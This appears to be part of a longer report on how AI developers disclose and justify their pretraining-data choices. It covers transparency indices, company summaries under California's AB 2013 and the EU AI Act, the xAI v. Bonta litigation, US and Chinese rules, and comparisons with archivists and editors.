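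Ettinger and colleagues class the Swiss model Apertus and Stanford's Marin as fully open, like Olmo. Marin's developers record their reasons before they run each experiment, on a public page that gives its hypothesis and goals. A paper written at the end of a project is a less reliable record, because the developers have to reconstruct their reasons after learning which choices worked.

This openness is why so much of the research on models' values uses Olmo. Researchers could count the left- and right-leaning documents in its corpus only because the institute published it. But the institute is a non-profit and its models are well behind the best commercial ones, so its practice may be a poor guide to what other teams choose or why.

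### What the large companies publish

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models. It names deduplication and classification among the cleaning methods. A classifier could be removing spam or rewarding a certain kind of prose, and the description fits both. In the card for the later Claude Opus 5, the Anthropic team starts the sections on training data, crowd workers and usage policy all on the same page. (Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for that model, a type of document that the law now requires, has more on the company's web crawler.)

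Anthropic discloses much more about its models' behaviour than about their pretraining data. In the Fable 5 card, it reports that some of the model's responses to users who discuss suicide and self-harm had got worse, and that it had largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt. Readers can't tell from this whether the problem began in the pretraining data.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best source for comparing companies. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, 20 of which concern data. Twelve of these cover how the company got its data, such as its five largest public datasets or the instructions it gave to people who wrote new text. Five cover the data's size, languages and subjects, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether an outsider could rebuild it. The other three cover processing. Two researchers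 scored every item separately and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time, and the companies could then dispute their scores.

The table shows the index's scores for eight of the companies, both for data and for policy on model behaviour. The models date from about the first half of 2025.

| Company and model | Getting data | Properties of data | Behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
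| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% | 75% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% | 75% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 17% | 20% | 50% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 17% | 20% | 75% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% | 75% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 67% |

The properties of data had the lowest average score of any area the index reports. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta earned their 20 per cent by disclosing the size of their data. All three release their models' weights, so a company can release a model's weights while disclosing almost nothing about the text it was trained on. OpenAI's 8 per cent is one indicator out of twelve, although the company filled in the researchers' questionnaire itself. Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI did not, so the researchers searched public documents instead.

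A company could earn a perfect score while revealing little about the reasons for its data choices. Only two of the 20 data indicators concern purposes. One covers the purpose of synthetic data, and the other covers the purpose of each processing method, which a company could satisfy by stating that a filter removes low-quality text. Parmar and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024 and found that most leading developers did not reveal their methods at all. Others documented small parts of the process without explaining their choices.

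The companies' average score over all 100 indicators rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall came from a harder test, since 55 indicators were new and the researchers had tightened others. But Wan and colleagues also found companies withholding facts that they had published before, and only seven companies submitted reports, down from 14 in 2024. Data was already a weak area in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), where ten developers averaged 20 per cent on it and Anthropic's Claude 2 scored zero.

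### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its hacking score

Unusually, the Chinese company Moonshot announced in October 2026 that it had deliberately removed material from a model's training, and it published the effect. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reports that the company wanted to reduce the offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro as concern grew about AI-powered hacking. Anyone can download the model and run it without supervision, so Moonshot had to act before releasing the weights.

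*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that removing material on cyberattacks lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 per cent, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. A model can apparently learn most of what it needs for hacking from other text, perhaps from ordinary programming. This suggests that it is hard to remove a trait by deleting the documents that most obviously teach it.

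However, the case may not involve pretraining. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) concludes from the two models' similar size that the new one uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, Moonshot probably removed the material from post-training data. Maier also notes that the announcement was a launch post, not a technical report. Outsiders can now test the released model, but they would need the version that scored 90.5 per cent to confirm the drop.

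Moonshot stated what kind of content it had removed, why, and what difference this made. Few developers have published all three for any decision about content. Moonshot's decision was easy to publicise because it made the company look responsible and raised no awkward questions about whose work it had used. There is also an accepted test of hacking ability, whereas a team that removed romantic fiction or opinion columns would have had no obvious score to report.

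### Published values

Companies are far more willing to publish the values they want a model to have than the details of their data choices. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec both cover in detail honesty, when a model should refuse and how it should handle political subjects. OpenAI wants its models to treat contested questions from an objective point of view by default.

Neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's constitution explains how the company chooses pretraining data. The Model Spec, at least in its 2025 versions, covers how models should behave and doesn't discuss the corpus. In the constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic says that it has to decide when to shape Claude's attitudes actively and when to leave them to ordinary training data, that it is responsible for the results either way, and that it is still working out its policies on this. Anthropic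 thus clearly acknowledges that the default corpus has some influence on Claude's character, but it gives no criteria for what the corpus should include.

The index shows the same imbalance. Its scores for behaviour policy make the companies look slightly better than they should, because two of the four indicators concern the system prompt and whether users can see the model's reasoning.

Companies could defend this emphasis by arguing that a published constitution reveals the more important part, since the available experiments suggest that post-training has more influence than pretraining on how an assistant refuses requests or discusses politics. But a constitution describes what a company intends. It doesn't cover preferences that entered the corpus unintentionally, which is the kind of effect a quality filter is most likely to have.

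### Why companies publish so little

Copyright is the most obvious reason developers say little about their data. Wan and colleagues argue that the lawsuits against AI developers discourage disclosure, and Anthropic settled one of those suits, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. A list of sources would give other authors and publishers the evidence they need to sue. Gebru and colleagues ran into legal concerns before the lawsuits began, while designing a form for documenting datasets. Product teams at large companies tended to skip questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the form. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked only for the relevant facts.

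Fear of lawsuits explains why a company would hide the titles of the books it trains on, but competition better explains why it would hide the instructions for its quality filter, which needn't mention any particular work. Good data takes a lot of money and experimentation to prepare, and a rival could copy a published method almost for free. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total, including $4 million for processing data and only $2 million for the final pretraining run.

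IBM published those figures, though, and met all of the index's data indicators. Wan and colleagues conclude from the range of scores that companies are largely free to choose how open they are. That is probably right, but the consequences of that choice differ between companies. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and a business customer may want to know where a model's data came from before relying on it. OpenAI and Google have hundreds of millions of ordinary users, few of whom would ask. One company that declined to take part told the researchers that this kind of transparency didn't suit developers who sell to businesses, which is hard to reconcile with the scores. Microsoft also declined in 2025, but a year later it published detailed token counts for MAI-Thinking-1, so competition evidently doesn't rule out publishing a data mixture.

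A third possibility is that many of the reasons were never written down. The Olmo 3 mixture shows how this can happen even to a team that intends to publish everything. Heineman lists sources of code and mathematics that the team replaced during development. Because the data kept changing, Ettinger and colleagues set the mixture in three rounds, each of which froze the results of the one before. They found the best balance of web topics on an older corpus, DCLM's, while colleagues were still building the new one, and expected the result to carry over. They then held web text at 75 per cent and code at 25 while they searched for the best mix of programming languages, although the final corpus is just under 7 per cent code. Nobody ever decided what the whole corpus should be like, so there was no single decision to explain.

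Commercial teams presumably work in much the same way, but under more time pressure and without a paper to write. There is little direct evidence of what records they keep. The spreadsheet from Bartz v. Anthropic shows that at least one company records the contents of its mixtures, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone there also wrote down the reasons for those choices.

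## What does the law require developers to disclose or control?

Developers choose what to reveal in voluntary records, but two laws now require some disclosure. The European Union's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of the training data for new general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's AB 2013 has required something similar since January 2026. Both laws mainly cover where the data comes from. The US federal government and China have instead set rules about the values a model may express, and China also applies its rules to the training data.

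### California's twelve topics

Under AB 2013, a developer must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system that Californians can use, including free ones. The statute, which AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* reproduces, lists twelve topics that the summary has to cover. Eight concern matters such as size, dates, copyright and personal information. The other four bear on selection. This table sets them beside the answers in OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*:

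| What the law asks | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| The sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers |
| How the datasets further the system's purpose | They help the systems "better understand human language and the world" |
| Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose | It uses "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
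| Whether the developer used synthetic data (giving the purpose is optional) | Yes, with no purpose given |

The law comes closest to covering quality filters in its disclosure requirement on data cleaning, which was stricter in an earlier draft. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), which analyzes the bill as it stood in June 2024, lists "a description of any cleaning, processing, or other modification" among the requirements. The final law requires developers to disclose only whether they cleaned, processed, or modified the data, and for what purpose, so a developer can say that it filters for quality without saying how it defines quality.

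Legislators dropped a requirement to describe each dataset. The law firm ECJ takes this as a sign that they thought a company's choice of datasets might itself be proprietary. Even so, ECJ thinks a single summary of all the datasets is arguably contrary to the law's text and purpose, though some developers may think it is enough.

The bill's author, Assembly member Jacqui Irwin, treated "the selection of training data" as the basis of public confidence in AI and hoped that people would use the summaries to compare competing systems. One obstacle, according to an academic article quoted in the committee's analysis, is that many companies reportedly don't document their training data even internally, for fear of finding personal information or copyrighted work in it. A disclosure law can't make companies share reasons they never wrote down, but it might lead them to start recording their reasons.

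The law is otherwise broad. It counts fine-tuning and testing as training, so a summary should cover post-training data as well as the pretraining corpus. It applies to systems released since January 2022. It exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, but it applies to companies of any size. Goodwin (2026) warns companies that substantially modify someone else's model to check whether the law covers them.

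Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* says that the law has no exemption for trade secrets and sets no penalties. To enforce it, the state would probably have to sue under its general unfair competition law. When LawAI reviewed the statute, the attorney general had not issued guidance or begun enforcement.

### What the first summaries reveal

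OpenAI's summary is about 250 words long and names no datasets. It covers all of the company's systems together, so nobody could use it to compare two OpenAI models. OpenAI writes that it first used its datasets to develop systems in 2021, although it had published GPT-3 in 2020. The date presumably refers only to systems that the law covers.

Anthropic's filing is no more specific about datasets. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes both companies' filings as broad and well short of the details the companies regard as competitively sensitive. In a separate notice about model training, Anthropic lists "physical texts" among the material it gets from third parties, which fits the book-buying described in Bartz v. Anthropic. The notice doesn't identify the books or give Anthropic's reasons for buying them.

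Johnston writes in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic's disclosure under AB 2013 appears to be entirely AI-generated, having recognised Claude's habits of using many headings and bulleted lists with bold labels. Style is weak evidence of authorship, and a document drafted by a model can still be accurate. But if Johnston is right, any purposes the disclosure gives would be poor evidence of what the people who chose the data were thinking.

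xAI published its own disclosure on 30 December 2025 and described it as revealing no trade secrets, according to PPC Land (2026). It too names only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material, as reported by Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* If xAI has rewritten part of its corpus as Musk planned, the question about modifications would oblige it to say that it changed the data and for what purpose. That could be the law's most useful application to a model's politics, but a purpose as general as OpenAI's would hide it.

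### xAI v. Bonta

xAI had sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, the day before it published that disclosure. It argued that the law violated the US Constitution in three ways.

In one claim, xAI argued that forcing it to publish its trade secrets would destroy their value and so violate the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI as calling training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that xAI said in a later motion that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it trains its models.

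The judge, Jesus Bernal, accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had relied on abstractions and hypotheticals. According to PPC Land, xAI acknowledged that many AI developers use overlapping datasets. xAI never alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. To succeed, it would probably have to show the court how its data differs from other developers' data, which might tell outsiders more about its choices than any summary has.

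xAI also argued that the law forces it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment. Courts apply different tests to such laws. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. Commercial speech gets an easier test, in which the rule must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Bernal thought that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they inform people who are deciding whether to use a product. His order, quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), gives xAI a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point, which is less than the likelihood it needed.

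As part of this claim, xAI accused California of targeting training data to influence the viewpoints that the company's models express. The accusation only makes sense if training data affects a model's viewpoints, which Musk evidently believes. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support the accusation. The phrase about biased data that xAI quoted came from a labour federation that supported the bill. Bernal accepted that some people might choose or avoid models because of perceived political bias in the training data, and said they were entitled to do so.

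xAI's vagueness claim also failed. The company argued that the law doesn't define "dataset" or "data point" and that its list of topics is open-ended. Bernal noted that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint. He also reasoned that a law with an incomplete list is likely to be clear enough, since courts have upheld laws with no list.

On 4 March 2026, Bernal refused to suspend enforcement while the case continued. Bernal did allow xAI to bring the case, because the company had complied only in part and the state would not rule out acting against it. The state's lawyers have therefore not said whether a summary as brief as xAI's is enough.

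On appeal, xAI argued that the only interest California had put forward, "consumer curiosity", isn't sufficient (MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026)). In a September reply, it added that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. Bonta answered that the law gives people facts they need to choose between models, and called this "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The state also argued that the summaries help people assess where a system's biases or limitations might come from. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting a relaxed test for laws like this one (the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)).

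The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The main constitutional questions are still open because the court is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief. Legal experts told Transformer that a broad ruling could endanger other transparency laws (*The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*).

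California's argument about biases is reasonable in principle, but the summaries published so far can't support it. To trace a political lean to the corpus, a reader would need at least the main sources and their shares of training. Even then, the comparison might not reveal much, because Ceron and colleagues found that different teams' corpora had similar political leanings. The summaries would be more useful for spotting a developer that had done something unusual.

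### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The main purpose is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. In July 2025, the European Commission issued a template that every provider must use. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duty with fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

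That date seems to have prompted OpenAI to publish its summaries. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) are both marked as first versions and dated 29 and 30 July, though GPT-5.2 had been released the previous December. OpenAI was on time with its next flagship model. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, a day before the model went on sale in the EU.

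The template has sections on public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, web crawling, user data and synthetic data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra summary fills seven pages and is more informative than its Californian one, if only because the form asks more precise questions. These are some of its answers:

| Subject | What OpenAI disclosed for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens |
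| Large public datasets | Common Crawl |
| Commercial licences from rightsholders | Neither "yes" nor "no", but "Other" |
| Most relevant domains crawled | Types of site, such as research repositories and government resources |
| User data | Taken from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
| Models used to make synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and unnamed internal and third-party models |
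| Other information about data processing | Not applicable |

The template's size ranges are wide. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so it would include both Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens and a corpus nearly 6,000 times smaller.

The domain names would be the most useful part of the disclosure for anyone studying a model's politics. The template calls for a list of the largest tenth of the domains crawled, measured by the amount of content taken from each, with a shorter list for small companies. OpenAI named no domains and listed only types of site. That doesn't seem to meet the request, and the Commission could now ask for more. With the names, researchers could look for left- and right-leaning news outlets, as Ceron and colleagues did for Dolma 3, but they still couldn't tell how much each outlet contributed or how many times the model trained on it.

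OpenAI's answer on synthetic data is more informative about where the model's character may have come from. Three earlier OpenAI models and unnamed models from other companies generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data. OpenAI used synthetic examples where specialised data was scarce, including for instruction following, reasoning and safety. GPT-6 Astra could therefore have picked up some of the older assistants' habits. The summary doesn't give the amount of synthetic data, so it's impossible to say how likely that is.

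The template requires almost no information about how developers judge the quality of text. Its section on data processing has one question about respecting website owners' wishes and another about removing illegal content. For the second, OpenAI lists keyword rules, matching against known files, and classifiers. Developers would describe a quality filter under "other information", which is optional, and OpenAI entered "N/A". Elsewhere it says only that it filtered the text "for quality and safety". The GPT-3 paper, published six years earlier, did identify the texts its filter used as examples of good quality.

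One entry also shows the limits of self-reporting. OpenAI lists its crawler's data collection period as March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015 and reports in California that it began collecting data in about 2018. The 2013 date may refer to pages in someone else's archive, but readers of the summary can't check.

### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be truthful when someone asks for facts or analysis, and to be neutral, non-partisan tools that don't favour "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example. Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.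 If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and didn't fix the problem, the vendor pays for the model's removal.

None of this is a rule about training data. A vendor can show it is open about any ideological judgements by disclosing its system prompt, specification, evaluations or similar documents. The order asks agencies to avoid demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on what agencies should request. Its basic list contains an acceptable-use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to report bad answers. A data card could describe the training data, but a vendor can supply a model card instead.

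The word "intentionally" in the order matters most for the hypothesis about a data team's values. Dolma 3 leans left, but nobody appears to have planned this. A model that picked up a lean from such a corpus might fail the truthfulness test on some question, but its developer would not have encoded the lean intentionally. A team that deliberately rebalanced its corpus, in either direction, would find it harder to argue that a resulting lean was unintentional. Read literally, the order could apply to Musk's plan to rewrite Grok's corpus, although it was plainly written with the opposite politics in mind.

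The order's best-known example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders in pictures. This was evidently Google's Gemini, and Google attributed the fault to tuning meant to make the pictures show a range of people. A government that wanted to prevent that failure would therefore learn little from examining the pretraining corpus.

### China's limits on training data

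China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. They also require developers to use lawful sources and to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. The detailed thresholds are in TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document has these rules for data:

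| Check | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A source, before and after collection | Reject it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful |
| Manual sample of the whole corpus | At least 4,000 items, of which at least 98% must pass |
| Sample checked with keywords and classifiers | At least 10% of the corpus, of which at least 98% must pass |

An item passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight come under violations of core socialist values, and others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. The document also regulates the mixture of text, instructing developers who use foreign text to combine it sensibly with domestic text.

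Because the manual sample has a fixed minimum, its accuracy hardly depends on the size of the corpus. If a share *q* of the items breaks the rules, the chance that a random sample of 4,000 passes is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{80} \binom{4000}{k} q^k (1-q)^{4000-k}$$

since 80 failures are 2 per cent of 4,000. A corpus with 1.5 per cent of forbidden items would nearly always pass, while one with 2.5 per cent would pass only about one time in fifty. So the test separates corpora well on either side of the limit, provided that the people who read the items agree about what breaks the rules.

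A 2 per cent limit still allows many forbidden documents. Olmo 3's web pool contained 9.7 billion documents after the team removed duplicates, and 2 per cent of that would be 194 million. Tice and colleagues changed their models' answers about AI by adding documents that made up only 1 per cent of the corpus. Those documents all pushed the answers in the same direction, though, and scattered forbidden items would probably have a much weaker effect.

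This may be why the rules cover the model's answers as well as the corpus. The same document requires a developer to keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of another 500 questions, on subjects that include China's political system, history and national heroes, so it can't comply by avoiding politics altogether. Both limits together give a developer good reason to choose training text that gives acceptable answers, as well as to remove text that doesn't.

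Waight and colleagues found that the government also supplies some of the available text. The content rules would remove many of its critics' documents and leave its own, so the rules and the government's text push a model's answers in the same direction. The values that shape the corpus here are openly the state's, and the data team has to apply them whether or not it agrees with them.

### Four regimes compared

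Chinese regulators can require a company to explain the sources, size, types and labelling rules of its training data, but the company doesn't have to publish the explanation. In the other three regimes, officials don't routinely inspect the training data.

| Regime | Must developers disclose the contents? | Must they disclose their reasons? | Does the state judge the content? |
|---|---|---|---|
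| California, AB 2013 | Yes, to the public, in outline | Only the purpose of the datasets and of any cleaning | No |
| EU, AI Act | Yes, to the public, including the main domains | No | Only whether it is legal |
| US, federal purchasing | No | Only ideological judgements they build in on purpose | It judges the model's answers, not the corpus |
| China | To regulators, on request | To regulators, in part | Yes, both the corpus and the answers |

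These rules barely address taste, and none of the four would require a developer to tell the public whose writing its filter favours. For GPT-3's filter, for example, OpenAI let Reddit's voters pick many of the examples of good writing. A developer that did the same today could tell Californians only that it processed its data to improve performance. In the EU it would have to name Common Crawl as a large public dataset, but could leave out the filter. American agencies would have no ground for complaint unless the developer had meant to favour Reddit's politics. Chinese inspectors would check whether the remaining pages contained anything forbidden, so a corpus of polite, well-written pages from the same narrow group of people could pass.

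## Should these choices be disclosed, and who should answer for them?

The argument for making developers explain their data choices starts from the fact that a few people make choices that affect a great many others. Ceron and colleagues cite an estimate that about 13 per cent of eligible British voters may have used conversational AI to inform their vote. Those voters could dispute an answer, but they could not look up the documents behind it or object to how they were chosen. Outside researchers have little more access. According to Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI*, journalists and scholars have to study open corpora such as C4 instead of the ones used for products like ChatGPT.

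### Contents and reasons

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that a fuller list of contents would not solve this. A list shows what a corpus contains but not why, and people need the reasons before they can contest a choice. For example, nobody outside the big labs knows how their crawlers decide which pages to fetch first, though earlier research suggests that such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites.

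The corpus for BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, supports Orr's point. Its GitHub code came only from files under the GPL, a licence that obliges anyone who distributes a modified program to share the source code. Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023) explain in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* that a bug had removed all the other GitHub code. A reader with only a list of contents might instead conclude that the builders were devoted to free software.

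Orr also argues that documentation written afterwards turns improvised decisions into an orderly story, so readers can't tell that anyone might have chosen differently. Orr and Crawford (2024) had heard about many such decisions when they interviewed 18 dataset creators for *The social construction of datasets*. One of C4's builders said the team took its list of bad words unchanged because editing it would have meant "putting our own beliefs" into the corpus. The same person called the filter "very poor and boneheaded" for its purpose. Another interviewee said reviewers tend to copy a paper's stated limitations into their rejections, which gives researchers a reason to leave them out. Most of the 18 worked at universities and non-profits, and company staff were reluctant to talk, so there is less evidence about commercial labs, where the choices affect the most people.

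Ceron and colleagues suggest that policymakers could demand an "explanation of specific choices taken when curating training data". They want outsiders to be able to trace a model's behaviour to its cause. They don't ask for equal amounts of left- and right-leaning text, and they doubt that real neutrality is possible. Explanations would also help outsiders judge whether anyone intended a lean, which they can't tell from the contents of the data alone.

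Few users would read an explanation of a filter's cutoff. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, think companies should first decide who a disclosure is for and what decisions it will inform. The most likely readers of disclosures about data choices are journalists, academics and non-profits. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, want disclosure laws to serve these groups because they can explain technical details to everyone else.

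### Objections to disclosure

The effects of data selection may be small, which would justify asking for less disclosure, perhaps a page on each of the few decisions that changed the corpus most. Tice and colleagues hardly changed their models' general personality even with documents written for the purpose, and different teams' corpora have very similar political content. But that similarity is a poor argument for secrecy. If every lab's model has the same lean, users can't avoid it by switching products. Shen and colleagues make the related point that consumer pressure only works if buyers have a real alternative. We also only know that the corpora are similar because their builders published them.

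If post-training shapes an assistant more than the corpus does, it seems right to start disclosure there, though this is a reason to document both stages. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer can give extra weight to minority views later in training, so a representative corpus is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. Anyone who wants to know whether a model is biased therefore has to test it.

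Testing also takes less work than inspecting trillions of tokens, and it doesn't require a company to reveal any secrets. For most users, a good test will be more useful than any description of the corpus. But testers only find what they think to look for, and they can't tell from a bad result alone where the fault came from. In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Orr gives examples of birds, plants and other wildlife that C4's word filter would have removed. Hardly anyone would test a model for gaps in its knowledge of birds without first seeing the word list.

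Companies say that disclosure gives away trade secrets, as xAI did in court. Some of what a data team knows is valuable. But a company could say, without helping a rival much, that it favours explanatory prose and that this preference removed most of the diaries from its corpus. It could also publish the details a year late, when newer models would have replaced the one they describe.

The fear of lawsuits is harder to answer. Shen and colleagues point out that California would enforce its disclosure rules through a law that caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, while an honest disclosure could expose a company to far larger copyright or privacy claims. A company might rationally prefer to break the disclosure law. Publishing the reasons for a filter's cutoff should at least be safer than publishing a list of sources.

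Another danger is that a government that can demand reasons will use them to press its own views. The Open Markets Institute (2026), an American anti-monopoly group, replied to xAI's lawsuit that "Transparency is not censorship." Stephany Kim of the Knight First Amendment Institute said that the companies building these systems shouldn't also decide what the public gets to know about them. These replies work well for plain facts, such as the size of a corpus, but less well for judgements. If a team recorded that it had dropped a news site for bad writing, a hostile politician could cite the record as a grievance. The US government already has rules against buying models with undisclosed ideological judgements built in.

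Engineers who expect hostile readers will write meaningless reasons, or avoid judgements that need reasons. A former Google employee told Orr and Crawford that the company never wanted to be in the position of saying that some web content was better than other content. Its lawyers let the C4 team publish only instructions for rebuilding the corpus, not the corpus itself. A law could reduce the danger by requiring companies to publish their reasons to everyone and giving no official the power to approve them. Even so, a legal duty to give reasons is harder to defend than one to give facts, and companies could do a good deal voluntarily.

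### Editors, librarians and archivists

Newspaper editors also choose what people get to read. They owe readers accuracy and corrections, and they put their names to the result, but they don't owe readers balance or an explanation for every rejected article. Readers can see the slant on the page and buy a different paper. A developer that publishes a constitution is in a similar position for the values it intends, but not for its pretraining corpus, because users never see the documents that the team chose.

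The people who train a model on news articles, not the articles' editors, must answer for how that text affects the model. Jo and Gebru (2019) observe in *Lessons from Archives* that commercial news organisations write to keep their readers and market share, without considering how an article might affect a model.

Librarians owe the public access to a wide range of views. The American Library Association's code of ethics requires them to keep their personal convictions separate from their professional duties, and the same separation is at issue for people who select pretraining data. Library users can search the catalogue, notice a gap and ask for the missing book, but closed corpora have no public catalogue. A bad library book also carries its author's name, while a model trained on it may repeat its opinions in the same voice it uses for everything else.

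Jo and Gebru prefer to compare data teams with archivists, who have to account for their selections to future generations. They interviewed archivists at the Hoover archives in California about how the archives select material. Committees write a mission statement and then a more specific collection policy. Curators judge whether each collection fits, how rare and authentic it is, and what later generations might want from it. Processors then go through the items and may discard some as private or irrelevant. Archivists keep records of these decisions, and many belong to professional bodies that can expel them for breaking a code of conduct.

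Jo and Gebru wrote a mission statement that OpenAI might have published for WebText. It describes a corpus for research, not commercial use, selected only by the three-vote rule and the removal of Wikipedia. Such a statement wouldn't have changed WebText, but it might have made people hesitate before later reusing Reddit links as a standard of good writing. Jo and Gebru also drafted a statement for a companion corpus of English from Americans who rarely write online, to be collected through oral histories and kits sent to rural areas.

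Nobody could appraise billions of web pages the way an archivist appraises a box of letters. AI developers could much more easily write a mission statement and collection policy, as archives do, because a few decisions shape most of a corpus. The way archivists enforce their standards would not carry over, because data engineers have no professional body that could expel them, and most of them work for companies with a product to sell. Archivists have had biases too. Until social history became popular in the 1960s, archives mostly kept the papers of governments and elites. Jo and Gebru concede that selective collecting concentrates power in the people who select, but they think several reviewers who keep written records are safer than one engineer who works alone and keeps none.

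### Who answers now

At the moment, often no one takes responsibility for these choices. Orr and Crawford's interviewees mostly passed it to their lawyers or to whoever used the dataset. Nine people worked on the Google project that produced C4, and one of them recalled that "none of us was the dataset person". *Building Better Datasets* (2024) also notes that the work is split into separate pieces, so no one person can vouch for every part.

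A company could appoint a senior person who has to know how it built the corpus and answer questions about it, much as an editor answers for articles that other people wrote. The company itself should be legally responsible, since it earns the money and only it can retrain the model. Publishing the names of junior engineers would expose them to harassment and explain very little, because they make most of these choices jointly. A team that borrows a filter should answer for how it uses that filter.

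### A stricter filter and the contents summary

Documentation, measurements, interactive displays and direct access to data complement each other, according to Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1*. An invented example helps to show how much each kind of disclosure would reveal. Suppose a team has a classifier that rates web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. It raises the cutoff from 2 to 3 because the models then score better on benchmarks. The numbers below are also invented:

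| Kind of page | Tokens kept at cutoff 2 (trillions) | Share | Tokens kept at cutoff 3 (trillions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons and reference works | 2.0 | 40% | 1.6 | 80% |
| News and opinion | 1.5 | 30% | 0.3 | 15% |
| Personal writing (blogs, diaries, stories) | 1.5 | 30% | 0.1 | 5% |
| Total | 5.0 | 100% | 2.0 | 100% |

The team still wants to train on 5 trillion tokens of web text, so it uses each remaining page two and a half times on average. The model is therefore trained on 0.25 trillion tokens of personal writing instead of 1.5 trillion, although nobody on the team objects to such writing.

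A contents summary like the current ones would not reveal the change. The company would name Common Crawl as a source and say that it filters for quality both before and after the change, and both totals fall in the same size range on the European form. If the company listed its main domains in full, as the form requests, a careful reader might notice that some blogging sites had dropped out, but couldn't tell whether the cause was a filter, a licence dispute or a blocked crawler.

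### A log of decisions

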